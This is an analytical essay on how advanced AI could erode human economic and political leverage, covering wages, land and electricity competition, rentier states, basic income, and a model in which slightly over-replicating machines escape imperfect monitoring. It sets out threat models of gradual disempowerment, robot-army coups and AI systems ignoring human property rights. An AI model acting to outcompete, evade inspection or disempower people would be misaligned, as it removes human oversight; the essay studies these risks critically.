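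*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by Hanson, puts the same idea into a growth model. As in Restrepo's model, no worker can earn more than a machine replacement costs, so wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson assumed that these prices halve every two years. At that rate, a wage of $150 a day drops below $80 within two years and below $5 within ten. Output meanwhile grows by 45% a year, reaching about 90 times its initial level after a decade. Anyone who kept a constant share of the world's capital would therefore become much richer even as their wage fell toward zero. An Econlib post about a conversation with Hanson describes the same split, in which machines vastly outnumber people and earn only their subsistence, while people continue to consume well above theirs.

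Wages don't collapse in every version of the model. If customers still want services that only people can provide, and this work keeps a constant share of output, wages again rise with the economy. A more serious limitation is that the model has one price for computers and one for everything else, so it can't show food or land becoming more expensive than other goods, which is what would threaten a person living on capital. The model's timing also deserves little trust. Hanson cited a projection that the world economy would begin doubling every one to two years around 2025, but it is still growing at a small fraction of that speed.

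### A long comfortable period

In 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud describes a period of plenty that could last a long time before scarcity returns. Services become far better and cheaper, and people live in something like luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. They have lost most of their influence, but there is little pressure to take anything more from them. After enough doublings of the machine economy, some basic resource becomes scarce again. Duvenaud has no strong view on whether it will be land, energy or something else.

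He imagines a group of 10 or 100 people who live on an acre they own, have opted out of the economy and bother nobody. But the acre's sunlight and energy sustain a few small brains only for their own benefit, and the same resources could run perhaps millions of digital minds, which many might find more sympathetic and morally superior. The government, or the rest of the economy, begins to regard the arrangement as "criminally decadent". The pressure on the group is then moral as well as economic, because others condemn it for the opportunity cost of its land and energy.

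The pressure could begin with an ordinary property tax. Duvenaud points out that people already defend such taxes by saying they push older owners out of houses larger than they need and make room for families. In the household example, suppose a tax takes a fifth of the land's rental value, which is $2 a day at the start. The owners live off the land directly, so they have to pay the tax out of their other income. The tax rises by 10% a year along with the rent, and after about 60 years it takes all of that income. The owners then have to sell, even though nobody has broken any law or seized any property.

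The effect of the tax on people as a whole depends on who receives the revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes taxes on land and energy in its survey of ways to share the gains from automation. A land tax can't reduce the amount of land, so it does less damage to production than most taxes. If the government returned the revenue to everyone equally, a household with no land would receive a payment that rose with the price of its necessities. Duvenaud's version is frightening because it assumes the revenue goes elsewhere.

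### How much a person uses

A person's metabolism runs at about 100 watts, which is what 2,000 kilocalories a day comes to. People writing about this subject often use the figure to show how cheap humans are to keep, but people actually use much more than that. These are rough world averages:

| Quantity | Amount per person | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in food | 100 watts | The physical minimum for keeping someone alive |
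| All energy use | 2,400 watts | How much energy present lifestyles take |
| Cropland | 0.2 hectares | How much land present farming needs |
| Solar power that this cropland could yield | 20,000 watts | What machines could gain from the land |

The energy figure includes industry and transport. Americans use nearly four times the world average. The cropland figure excludes pasture, which takes up about another 0.4 hectares per person. The last row is based on a solar farm yield of about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Solar panels capture sunlight so much more efficiently than crops that the cropland used to feed one person could supply about 200 times as much energy in electricity as it does in food.

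The 100-watt figure is useful for judging whether a rich civilization could keep people alive at trivial cost if it wanted to, but not for estimating what a machine's owner would pay for the land that feeds them. The 20,000-watt figure is a closer guide to that price, and it is why land could become a problem long before human metabolism did. Better ways of making food would narrow the gap. Growing staple crops indoors under lamps saves land, but the lamps use far more energy than the food contains.

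Covered with solar panels, Duvenaud's acre would yield about 40,000 watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the acre could power about 2,000 minds as efficient as ours. To power a million, each would have to run on 0.04 watts, 500 times less than a brain uses. Present hardware is nowhere near this efficient, and a single leading AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as ten human bodies. The charge that people use land wastefully would still have some force if the acre could support 2,000 minds instead of 10 people, but "millions" would be possible only much further in the future.

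### Data centres and electricity bills

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that data centres used about 4.5% of electricity in the United States in 2024, more than double what they used five years earlier, and gives a projection of 9–17% for 2030. If their use doubled another four and a half times from its 2024 level, it would equal the country's entire 2024 supply. This growth makes electricity the best current test of whether machines are outbidding people.

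Watten and colleagues estimate that data centres made household electricity slightly cheaper up to 2024. A simple comparison of states could mislead, because companies may build data centres where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers therefore used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and attract data centres, but the plan should not otherwise affect today's electricity prices after controlling for population and GDP. Between 2015 and 2024, a doubling of data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 3.5%, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 12.1%. The effect was about half as large for 2019–2024.

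This can happen because much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power stations that cost the same however much people use them. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year and delivers 1,000 gigawatt-hours, so customers pay an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre adds 200 gigawatt-hours. If the extra supply costs 7 cents, the average falls to 9.5 cents. If it costs 13 cents, the average rises to 10.5. New customers therefore help everyone else only while new supply is cheaper than the existing average. Watten and colleagues warn that this may no longer hold, because gas turbines have long waiting lists and transformers are in short supply. (Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from electricity companies, but their warning points in the opposite direction from their main result.)

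Evidence from 2025 and 2026 looks worse, although it concerns wholesale costs rather than what households paid. It comes mainly from PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Utility Dive reported that wholesale power there cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% from 2024. In the first seven months of 2026, the cost per megawatt-hour was 46% higher than a year earlier. Existing and forecast data centres accounted for $10.48, or 9%, of the 2026 cost per megawatt-hour (Utility Dive, 2026). If suppliers passed that $10.48 on in full, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more each month.

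The $10.48 covers only capacity charges, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. It leaves out any effect of data centres on the price of the electricity itself or on the cost of new transmission lines. Monitoring Analytics (2026), the independent monitor of the PJM market, attributes $29.4 billion of the capacity charges from the last four auctions, or 46.2% of the total, to data centres. It wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction so that other customers don't pay for it.

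In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost to data centres, including about $6.2 billion for data centres that companies had yet to build, Utility Dive reported. Households can therefore pay more because of a forecast, even if the data centres never open.

Transmission costs are a second way data centres can raise household electricity bills. Lapp (2026), who represents Maryland's electricity customers and so has a side in the dispute, complained that those customers are paying $2 billion of a $22 billion transmission programme although the state has few data centres to share the cost. Fortune (2026) cites a projection that rates in PJM could rise by up to 60% over five years. The top of that range is about 10% a year, the rate in the household example. But the example depends on that rate continuing for 35 years and applying to all necessities, and electricity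 is a small part of most budgets.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would happen in Texas if companies built all 371 data centres they had announced for 2030. These would draw up to 38.9 gigawatts, about as much power as the bodies of 389 million people use. In the main case, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour between May and October, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and transmission charges caused the rest. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather was used.

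The increase fell to 0.92 cents if companies could build gas plants beside the data centres. Location had an even greater effect on whether the grid could meet demand. Without new infrastructure, adding 5 gigawatts of demand in Houston left about 35 gigawatt-hours unserved in a season, while adding the same amount in the small town of Childress left more than 500 times as much unserved. Texas may have enough energy overall and still be short of it in particular places. Local shortages of this kind are likely to appear long before the world runs out of any resource.

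Disputes over land and water are mostly local too. Watten and colleagues mention bills in state legislatures to ban new data centres, moratoriums in many cities and towns, and complaints about water use, noise and air pollution. Roughly 70% of Americans say they would oppose a data centre near them. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge meant to protect other customers from higher bills. Land doesn't always go to the highest bidder, because residents who can't outbid a technology company can still get their town council to refuse it. However, none of this is evidence that data centres are displacing farms on a scale that affects food prices.

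### More supply on Earth and beyond it

Barnett's essay for Epoch AI describes land and energy as inputs that investment can't expand. This is nearly true of land, but it can be true of energy only in the very long run. American electricity demand grew throughout the second half of the twentieth century while real prices fell. In the Texas simulation, allowing new transmission lines as well as new generation and storage cut the annual investment needed from $16.7 billion to $4.54 billion. Part of the apparent scarcity therefore comes from limits on what companies can build and where they can build it.

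Growiec and colleagues expect the main bottleneck after full automation to be computers and robots rather than natural resources. Factories can make more computers and robots, so landowners would be less able to charge for land. However, the researchers assume this rather than derive it, because their model doesn't include land as a separate input. Computers and robots also need energy and land.

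More supply can protect people even if it only caps prices well above their current level. Suppose the price of necessities in the household example rises by 10% a year for about 17 years, until it reaches five times its original level and new sources become cheap enough to stop the rise. The household's spending on necessities peaks at about 30% of its income, then declines as its income keeps growing. The household could afford necessities under any cap below about 28 times the original price, though at 20 times it would spend nearly 80% of its income on them at the peak. The legal limit on data centres that Smith discusses in Noahpinion would instead protect people by removing some of the competing bids for land and energy.

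Space could provide such a ceiling. If a company can run its computers in orbit for a certain price, it won't pay much more than that to run them in Kansas. Wiblin made a broader argument to Duvenaud, saying he expected people to have secured part of the Earth by agreement before scarcity became severe, and machines to find it much easier to expand into space than to fight over what was left. The Earth is a negligible part of what is available in space, so he saw little reason for machines to want the last of it.

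Duvenaud asked who would make this agreement, and with whom. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government that valued the monkeys could protect their jungle. Without one, the city expands plot by plot, and eventually somebody lives next to the monkeys and wants room for a larger family. Room in outer space doesn't help that neighbour if the land next door is easier to reach. The same would be true of a company with machines on Earth whenever buying the adjoining field cost less than launching a factory into space.

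Wiblin replied that rival powers would need to divide up space anyway to avoid fighting over it, and that AI could make such agreements much easier to enforce. Duvenaud accepted that coordination would probably improve, but he worried that human influence would decline at the same time. By the time a lasting division of land and energy becomes possible, he argued, people may have too little say to be included in it.

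## Whether governments would keep supporting people they do not need

People who can't live on wages or property, and who can't outbid machines for land, would have to rely on their governments. A tax on large fortunes or a law against selling farmland to machines would protect them only while officials were willing to enforce it. Some officials would do so on principle. The political step of the argument is about what other officials would do once supporting people brings the state nothing in return, and whether principled governments could keep supporting them.

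### What states get from their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states treat people reasonably well mainly because they depend on them. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the regime. AI could generate the tax revenue, do the work of police and soldiers, and draft and apply the laws.

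In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in money or can affect who stays in power. They attribute states' growing concern for people over the past few centuries to moral ideas since the Enlightenment, to wealth and technology that made help affordable, and to the state's own interest in a free and educated population. In their view, AI would make help even more affordable, and its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict, but it would remove the state's own interest in having such a population. They call the result the intelligence curse and don't think it is inevitable.

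Taxes give an idea of how large the change could be. In the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes brought in only 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Around half came from income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mainly on work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, quote a formula for the most a government could raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

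(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes on work rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue from taxing work is about 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of all income, but about 5% when they receive 5%. In the second case, the government would have to fund itself mainly from the profits of machines.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He would be less afraid of a machine government that needed people than of a human government that didn't. He expects governments and companies that care most about growth to see people as "meddlesome parasites", since citizens without jobs would have plenty of time to campaign for a larger share of the output. Defenders of the machine economy might condemn these campaigns as prejudice against other kinds of minds.

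Being needed is a weaker protection than Duvenaud suggests. He says even the worst governments kill only a small fraction of their people, and mentions Cambodia as the probable record. But the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of all Cambodians in under four years, while relying on them to grow rice. Slaveholders also treated slaves brutally despite needing them. Rulers who need workers have a reason to keep enough of them alive, but they have a reason to treat them well only if educated and fairly free people produce more, as they have in industrial economies.

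### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they depend on rents, or payments for a resource such as oil. According to Drago and Laine, Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, and Norway about 30%. Resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than those with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine attribute it largely to incentives, since a government that sells oil earns nothing extra by building better schools.

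Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, yet where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals bring in no revenue, and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. Congo is therefore better evidence of what war does than of how a rich and secure government treats people it doesn't need. Bad government can also be a cause of dependence on oil as well as a result, because if rulers frighten off every other industry, oil will make up most of what is left.

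A better comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. (Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong.)

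Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. They expect rulers with oil money to enrich themselves and a small circle unless they fear losing power. At an interest rate of 4%, an income of $8,000 per citizen a year is worth $200,000, which is roughly what the rulers would lose per citizen if they were overthrown. If neglecting the public adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful revolt, the rulers' expected loss is $4,000 per citizen a year, and they gain by spending anything up to that amount on welfare that removes the added risk. If neglect adds only a tenth of a point, the limit is $200. Two equally rich and selfish governments could therefore treat people very differently.

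AI would change both the chance that a revolt succeeds and how much rulers would lose if it did. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and armed drones to make revolts much less likely to succeed, and add that a regime that bought off its people under threat can always return to repression. But if machines raised the rents 100-fold, reducing the risk of overthrow by even a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $20,000 per citizen a year. Rulers with more to lose should pay more to avoid a small risk, unless surveillance can remove that risk more cheaply than welfare does.

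Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and Norwegians are among the healthiest and richest people in the world. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service long before it found oil. This fits a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite. It found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If the same pattern holds for AI, the rich democracies would have a good chance of handling a windfall from it.

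Drago and Laine answer that few states are as well governed as Norway and that political freedom has been declining worldwide for 19 years. A more basic weakness of the comparison is that Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs Norwegians to work, vote and serve in the army. No oil state, even a badly governed one, has ever been able to do without people altogether.

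In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, government support depends on citizenship and hardly at all on work. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work. Citizens receive free health care, schooling and often an undemanding government job, while migrant labourers get little of this, although the economy would stop without them. Duvenaud sees a warning in nearby Saudi Arabia, where relatives of the royal family live comfortably on make-work jobs but have very little political freedom.

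### Pensioners and others who don't work

Rich democracies also spend heavily on people who produce nothing for the market. Public pensions alone cost about 8% of GDP in the average OECD country. Governments also pay to care for people whose disabilities are so severe that they will never work.

Working people pay for all this partly because they may need it themselves one day. They support today's pensioners because they expect the next generation to do the same for them. They pay for disability benefits because anyone can have a stroke or a car accident. Workers and pensioners can also vote.

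Taxpayers' fear of needing help themselves explains much of this support, but not all of it. Governments also support people disabled from birth, and no adult taxpayer can become one of them, though a taxpayer might have a disabled child, and parents vote. Poor people abroad are a clearer test because they don't vote in rich countries and seldom pay taxes there. The main donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024, roughly a twenty-fifth of what they spend on pensions, and they gave some of it to gain influence. Governments therefore seem to be somewhat generous towards people with neither votes nor economic value, but only on a small scale.

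Nazi Germany also killed people who couldn't work. Its posters told Germans how much a disabled person cost the nation over a lifetime, and in 1940 and 1941 doctors murdered about 70,000 patients in gas chambers. Hitler halted the gassing of patients in August 1941, partly because of protests from clergy and families, but staff kept killing them with drugs and starvation. The patients had no leverage, but their relatives had some because the regime needed their cooperation in the war.

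After AGI, nearly every voter would live on public support or income from property, so support would have a larger constituency than pensions have ever had. But those voters could no longer threaten to stop working. Their votes would protect them only if whoever controlled the police and the army, human or automated, respected the results. Today the leader of a coup has to win over many soldiers. Duvenaud fears that with a robot army, a few people with administrator access would be enough. Drago and Laine are less sure, because AI would let fewer people control an army but would also let programmers write limits on its use into the code.

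Support for non-workers today depends partly on workers, but less than the argument requires. It also rests on family ties, moral conviction and existing laws. Democracies would enter the age of AGI with all three, and dismantling them would take time and effort. No country's history can show whether they could survive for centuries if people had no economic leverage.

### Whether people would react in time

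In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual decline leave out how societies push back. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, all of which turn a loss of influence into further losses. Jedlička argues that real societies also have negative feedback, which slows a process down, because as more people lose their jobs or autonomy, more of them organize, and politicians and companies have to respond.

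The paper's examples of worker resistance include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 over issues that included AI. The people AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing than weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world. The European Union has strong social insurance and labour laws, and the Chinese Communist Party can control the use of AI directly. These systems might also fail, but probably in different ways and at different times.

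Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's anticipation of advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development, which can happen before the technology arrives. People frightened by a forecast of mass disempowerment could then prevent it from coming true.

This is a fair criticism of how the scenarios are built. Kulveit and colleagues consider protest, but they mostly assume that automated security forces would predict and suppress it. The historical examples support the criticism less than they seem to. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because studios couldn't make scripted television without them, and AGI would remove that leverage. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the British government put them down with hangings and penal transportation.

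Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and armies still need people, but that is also when people are least likely to resist if the first decades are comfortable. A household whose income rises every year has little reason to join a revolt over what its grandchildren will pay for land. This makes anticipation the most important part of Jedlička's argument, since people who organize only in response to hardship may be too late.

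Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely a successful reaction is, and concedes that rulers who suppress a revolt can entrench the existing order, perhaps permanently. Jedlička also concedes that decline could continue for a long time before unrest breaks out. The critique makes a smooth decline less plausible, but some of the alternatives it describes, such as civil conflict over AI, are not much more comforting.

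### Taxing machines

Any scheme for supporting people would have to withstand competition from other states as well as indifference at home. Drago and Laine warn that a state which taxed AI companies to pay its citizens could fall behind its rivals. Suppose two states each invest 40% of their output, and every $4 of investment adds $1 to yearly output, so both economies grow by 10% a year. If one of them diverts 5% of its output from investment to people, its growth falls to 8.75%, and after 50 years its economy is a little over half the size of the other's. This is a serious loss, though many countries live safely beside much larger neighbours. It also occurs only if the money comes out of investment, so a tax that only reduced what AI companies' owners spend on luxuries would not slow growth.

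The September 2026 survey by Growiec and colleagues compares policies under several scenarios. If AI remains a tool, or automates only some essential tasks, human work eventually becomes the scarce input again, and inequality rises at first and then falls. If AI automates every essential task, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots. In another scenario, AI systems control their own earnings and the human economy shrinks relative to theirs. In the last, AI systems ignore human property rights, which makes redistribution irrelevant. The policy analysis assumes this last scenario doesn't happen.

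The survey assesses how well each policy would reduce inequality if a government adopted it, but not whether governments would want to. It also measures inequality by the gap between people, although the lowest income matters more for survival. If a government gives everyone $20,000, the gap between a person with nothing and an owner with $1 million stays the same, so the payment by itself counts as neutral, even though the person with nothing can now buy food.

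Irwin and colleagues propose to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write and that companies bill for. With a 10% tax, the government of the customer's country would collect 10 cents on each $1 of tokens. An AI company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres, and countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Growiec and colleagues observe that AI profits have the same effect on inequality within a country whether they go to foreigners or to autonomous machines. A country that only imports AI could therefore face the problem of lost profits long before any machine owned property.

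Collecting the tax would be harder. AI companies could under-report tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the firms that rent out computing power to keep independent counts. If those counts proved unreliable, the AI company would pay a standard rate for its type of model, and as a last resort inspectors would examine the model's inner workings. Researchers haven't solved the technical problems of the first two methods, which leaves only inspection, the most intrusive of the three. Companies that run models on their own computers could escape the tax altogether. The United States has also threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and might do the same over this tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries act together, since a bloc is harder to intimidate.

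Growiec and colleagues find the token tax the least effective policy in the long run, because they expect AI software to become so abundant that its owners earn hardly any income from it. Their judgment may be too harsh, since the price of a token also covers the hardware that produces it. The proposal's exemption for sales between businesses is a bigger problem. In an economy where machines buy most of what other machines make, the tax would raise very little when people needed it most. Irwin and colleagues leave such an economy aside as an extreme forecast.

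Falling prices would reduce the revenue too. The tax Irwin and colleagues propose is a percentage of the price, so if the price falls 13-fold, revenue falls 13-fold unless people buy more. They argue that a token tax is steadier than a tax on computation, because a given text takes the same number of tokens even when engineers make the model more efficient. But that would be true of a fixed charge per token rather than a percentage.

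Even a tax that raised plenty of money would not solve the political problem, because it would give the government an income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, as oil does. Irwin and colleagues therefore urge governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive. An early law is easier to pass, but it will only keep helping people if later governments can't easily repeal it or divert the money. Sahoo recommends constitutional protection for the budgets of institutions that deal with long-term risks, so that only a supermajority could change those budgets. Public support for people could be protected in the same way. In his simulation, weaker safeguards only delayed an irreversible loss of human capacity to govern, from 15–20 years to 25–35, though these figures depend entirely on his assumptions.

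### Who would qualify for a basic income

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. No country has permanently adopted one. In trials, people have generally worked about as much as before and felt better off, according to Growiec and colleagues, but a trial in an economy full of jobs can't show how the politics would work in an economy without jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens would come to depend on governments that no longer depend on them. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If citizens rely on the government's payments instead, officials can reward supporters and punish critics. Duvenaud adds that people who have no other way to get ahead would become full-time activists for their own group's share. This would give the government another reason to reduce their influence.

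Governments would also have to decide who counts as "everyone". Drago and Laine doubt that states would extend payments to foreigners, and expect a world divided by country of birth. Payments could also shrink over generations as recipients have children. Suppose a government divides a fixed amount equally among all recipients, and 0.1% of them belong to communities that double in size every 25 years, while the number of other recipients stays constant. After about 250 years, these communities would make up half of all recipients, and each payment would be about half its original size. If people could copy themselves into computers, and every copy qualified, a group that started at the same share and doubled every month would make up half of all recipients in about ten months.

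Duvenaud concludes that the eligibility rule would determine which kinds of beings multiply. He thinks a stable system would need limits on reproduction or on which new beings qualify. Most rich countries have too few births to keep their populations steady, so large families aren't an urgent problem. But a government with the power to exclude digital copies could also use it to exclude people. A narrow constitutional definition of who qualifies would help prevent that, if courts could still enforce it.

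Governments can let the payment lose value more easily than they can remove people from the list of recipients. Growiec and colleagues point out that a payment fixed in dollars soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. They recommend tying it to income from capital, but expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases. Such lobbying could succeed without a vote to abolish the payment. If the payment rose more slowly than the price of necessities, recipients would eventually be unable to afford them even with a larger income than ever, like the household in the earlier example.

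### Shares in the machines

A public fund that owns shares in AI firms and other companies avoids part of this fight, because its income grows along with theirs. Suppose such a fund owns 10% of all capital in the United States and pays out everything it earns. If capital receives 40% of national income, each American gets about $3,600 a year. If automation raises capital's share to 95% and output tenfold, each gets about $85,000. The fund pays little while people can still earn wages and a lot once they can't. (Like private owners who spend their returns, it would slowly lose ground to owners who reinvest, so it would have to save part of its income.)

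Existing funds are much too small for this. Norway has one of the largest funds in the world and fewer than six million people. If it paid out 3% of the fund each year, every Norwegian would get about $9,000, or $25 a day, which is less than a third of the baker's $80 upkeep.

Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, in which individuals receive rights to a share of capital income that they can't sell or accumulate. This stops a few people from buying up everyone else's shares. They mention a proposal to make large companies give part of their stock to a public fund, in proportion to their sales in the country, so that moving abroad wouldn't reduce what they owe. A basic income funded by capital taxes could in theory spread income just as well, but it would give owners a reason to hide profits and fight the tax every year. A fund would have to overcome their opposition only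 once, when it acquires the shares.

A government that promised to support people could later cut the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the payment depends on the legislature's annual budget. This happened in a working democracy where nearly every voter receives the money. Shares in each person's own name would be harder to cut than a budget item, because a government would have to take property from millions of individuals, and the shares would be about as safe as other private property.

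Drago and Laine would rather keep people needed. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and later to give everyone AI systems that serve them personally. They also want stronger democratic institutions and better defences against AI disasters, so that governments have fewer reasons to centralize power. This plan addresses the incentive itself, but making workers more productive keeps them needed only while a person working with AI outperforms AI alone. That advantage might last for years in some jobs and months in others, and during that time workers could still strike for shares in the machines.

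## How competition could favour machines that mainly build machines

Shares in the machines are worth having only if the machines make things that people can buy. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a market economy in which people own every firm and all the electricity, the machines own nothing, and nobody seizes anything or raises a tax. Human consumption still falls to zero, because some machines have a small software flaw that makes them build slightly too many machines, and the firms that buy machines can't quite tell which ones have it.

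### An economy of 100 machines

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good that stands for everything people want. The supply of electricity is fixed. A machine is one unit of hardware plus the AI software that runs it. It lasts for one period, or generation, so the economy needs a steady supply of replacements. A single number, h, represents the software. The machine turns the first h units of its output into copies of itself, with the same software, and the rest into consumption goods. Each firm runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it, but can't change h.

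Ely and Szentes prove their results for a broad family of production functions, but one example shows how the results work. Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that receives e units produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. Human consumption is then highest with 100 machines. Each uses one unit of electricity to produce two units of output, a replacement for itself and a consumption good. A 101st machine would add slightly less than the one unit of output needed to replace it. If the consumption good costs $1, a unit of electricity also costs $1, so people earn $100 by selling electricity and spend it on 100 consumption goods.

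The same electricity could support 300 machines. Each would get a third of a unit and produce one unit of output, all of which would go into replacing the machine. This economy would have three times as many machines and produce nothing for people.

A flaw of 1% is enough to take the economy from the first state to the second. If every machine has h = 1.01, the number of machines grows by 1% a generation and each gets less electricity. The growth stops only when a machine can no longer make more than one copy. By then it has no output left for consumption goods, because it makes copies first. Owners could scrap the surplus machines long before that, but Ely and Szentes write that free scrapping would complicate their analysis without changing it qualitatively. Scrapping machines at random would still favour those that leave the most copies.

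### Prices when buyers can read the software

Ely and Szentes first suppose that buyers know every machine's software, so machines with different software trade at different prices. Suppose the market values any machine with h above 1 at nothing and all others at $1. A firm with an h = 1.1 machine would spend $1 on electricity to make 1.1 worthless machines and 0.9 consumption goods, which sell for 90 cents in total. The machine would not make a profit with any other amount of electricity either, so the firm unplugs it. Flawed machines therefore make no copies of themselves, and the efficient outcome is stable.

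Without the markdown, any flaw that appeared would spread. If every machine sold for $1 whatever its software, the firm would break even on the flawed machine and have no reason to unplug it. The efficient outcome would still be an equilibrium, because no firm could do better.

In the opposite case, buyers know nothing about the software, so all machines have the same price and get the same amount of electricity. A machine with h = 1.1 then leaves 1.1 copies for every copy a sound machine leaves. If one machine in 1,000 has the flaw at the start, half of all machines will have it after about 73 generations. The only stable equilibrium has 300 machines and no consumption.

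### Why almost perfect information also fails

The main result concerns the case in between. Before buying a machine, a firm sees a report of how many copies the machine that built it produced. The report contains a random error between −a and +a. Sound machines produce one copy each, so any report between 1 − a and 1 + a looks normal, and only a higher one gives a flawed machine away. Ely and Szentes make the penalty as harsh as possible by supposing that the market then destroys all the copies. The flawed machine's growth factor, or average number of surviving copies, is then:

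h × G(1 + a − h)

G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. The first factor is the machine's reproductive advantage, and the second is its chance of going undetected. If their product is greater than 1 for some h, machines with that h spread and the efficient outcome is unstable.

To find out whether it is, Ely and Szentes calculate how the product changes as h rises (their Equation 9):

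G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

Here g is the density of the error, which measures how common errors of a given size are. The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from getting caught more often. When h is barely above 1, a machine gets caught only if its error is very close to the maximum, which is extremely rare. The first term is therefore almost 1 and the second almost 0, so the growth factor rises above 1.

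For example, suppose errors never exceed 0.1 and become steadily rarer as they approach that limit:

| Extra copies per machine | Chance of getting caught | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.095% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |

A 0.1% flaw has a tenth of the advantage of a 1% flaw but a hundredth of the chance of getting caught, so prices eliminate large flaws and let small ones spread. Better monitoring only lowers the size below which flaws spread. If errors never exceeded 0.01, a machine with a 1% flaw would get caught half the time, but a 0.01% flaw would still spread, by about 0.005% a generation.

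Once the economy has 300 machines, adding a few sound ones doesn't help, because each gets a third of a unit of electricity like the others and can only replace itself. Ely and Szentes conclude that zero consumption is the only stable equilibrium unless buyers understand the machines perfectly. The theorem gives no timescale. A flaw that gave machines a half-percent reproductive advantage per generation would take about 1,400 generations to spread from one machine in 1,000 to half of them.

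### What the result depends on

The proof requires measurement errors to become rare near their limit. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with a 1% flaw would be caught 5% of the time and one with a 0.1% flaw 0.5% of the time. Both would die out, and prices could protect the efficient outcome even though information was imperfect. The assumption is reasonable, since large measurement errors are usually rarer than small ones, but the result depends on it more than the phrase "even the slightest departure from perfect transparency" suggests.

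A more important assumption is that each machine copies its own software into the machines it builds. Today a chip factory ships hardware without any AI on it, and a developer or customer installs an approved version. If firms in the model did the same, a flawed machine would build 1.01 sound machines, and the flaw would never spread. Computers can also compare a copy with the original by calculating a short fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint changes if even one character does, so a small flaw is as easy to catch as a large one. This safeguard is weaker when AI systems help to train their successors, because a newly trained system has no original to compare it with. Ely and Szentes mention this kind of training as a less literal, present-day version of machines building machines.

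The model also has no regulator. Suppose inspectors examined a random 1% of machines each generation, recognised every flaw and destroyed the copies of the flawed machines. The fastest-growing flaw in the table gains about 0.5% a generation and would lose 1% to inspection, so it would die out. Even modest random inspection would therefore be enough if inspectors could recognise arbitrarily small flaws, but that would be hard in software that people can't fully read.

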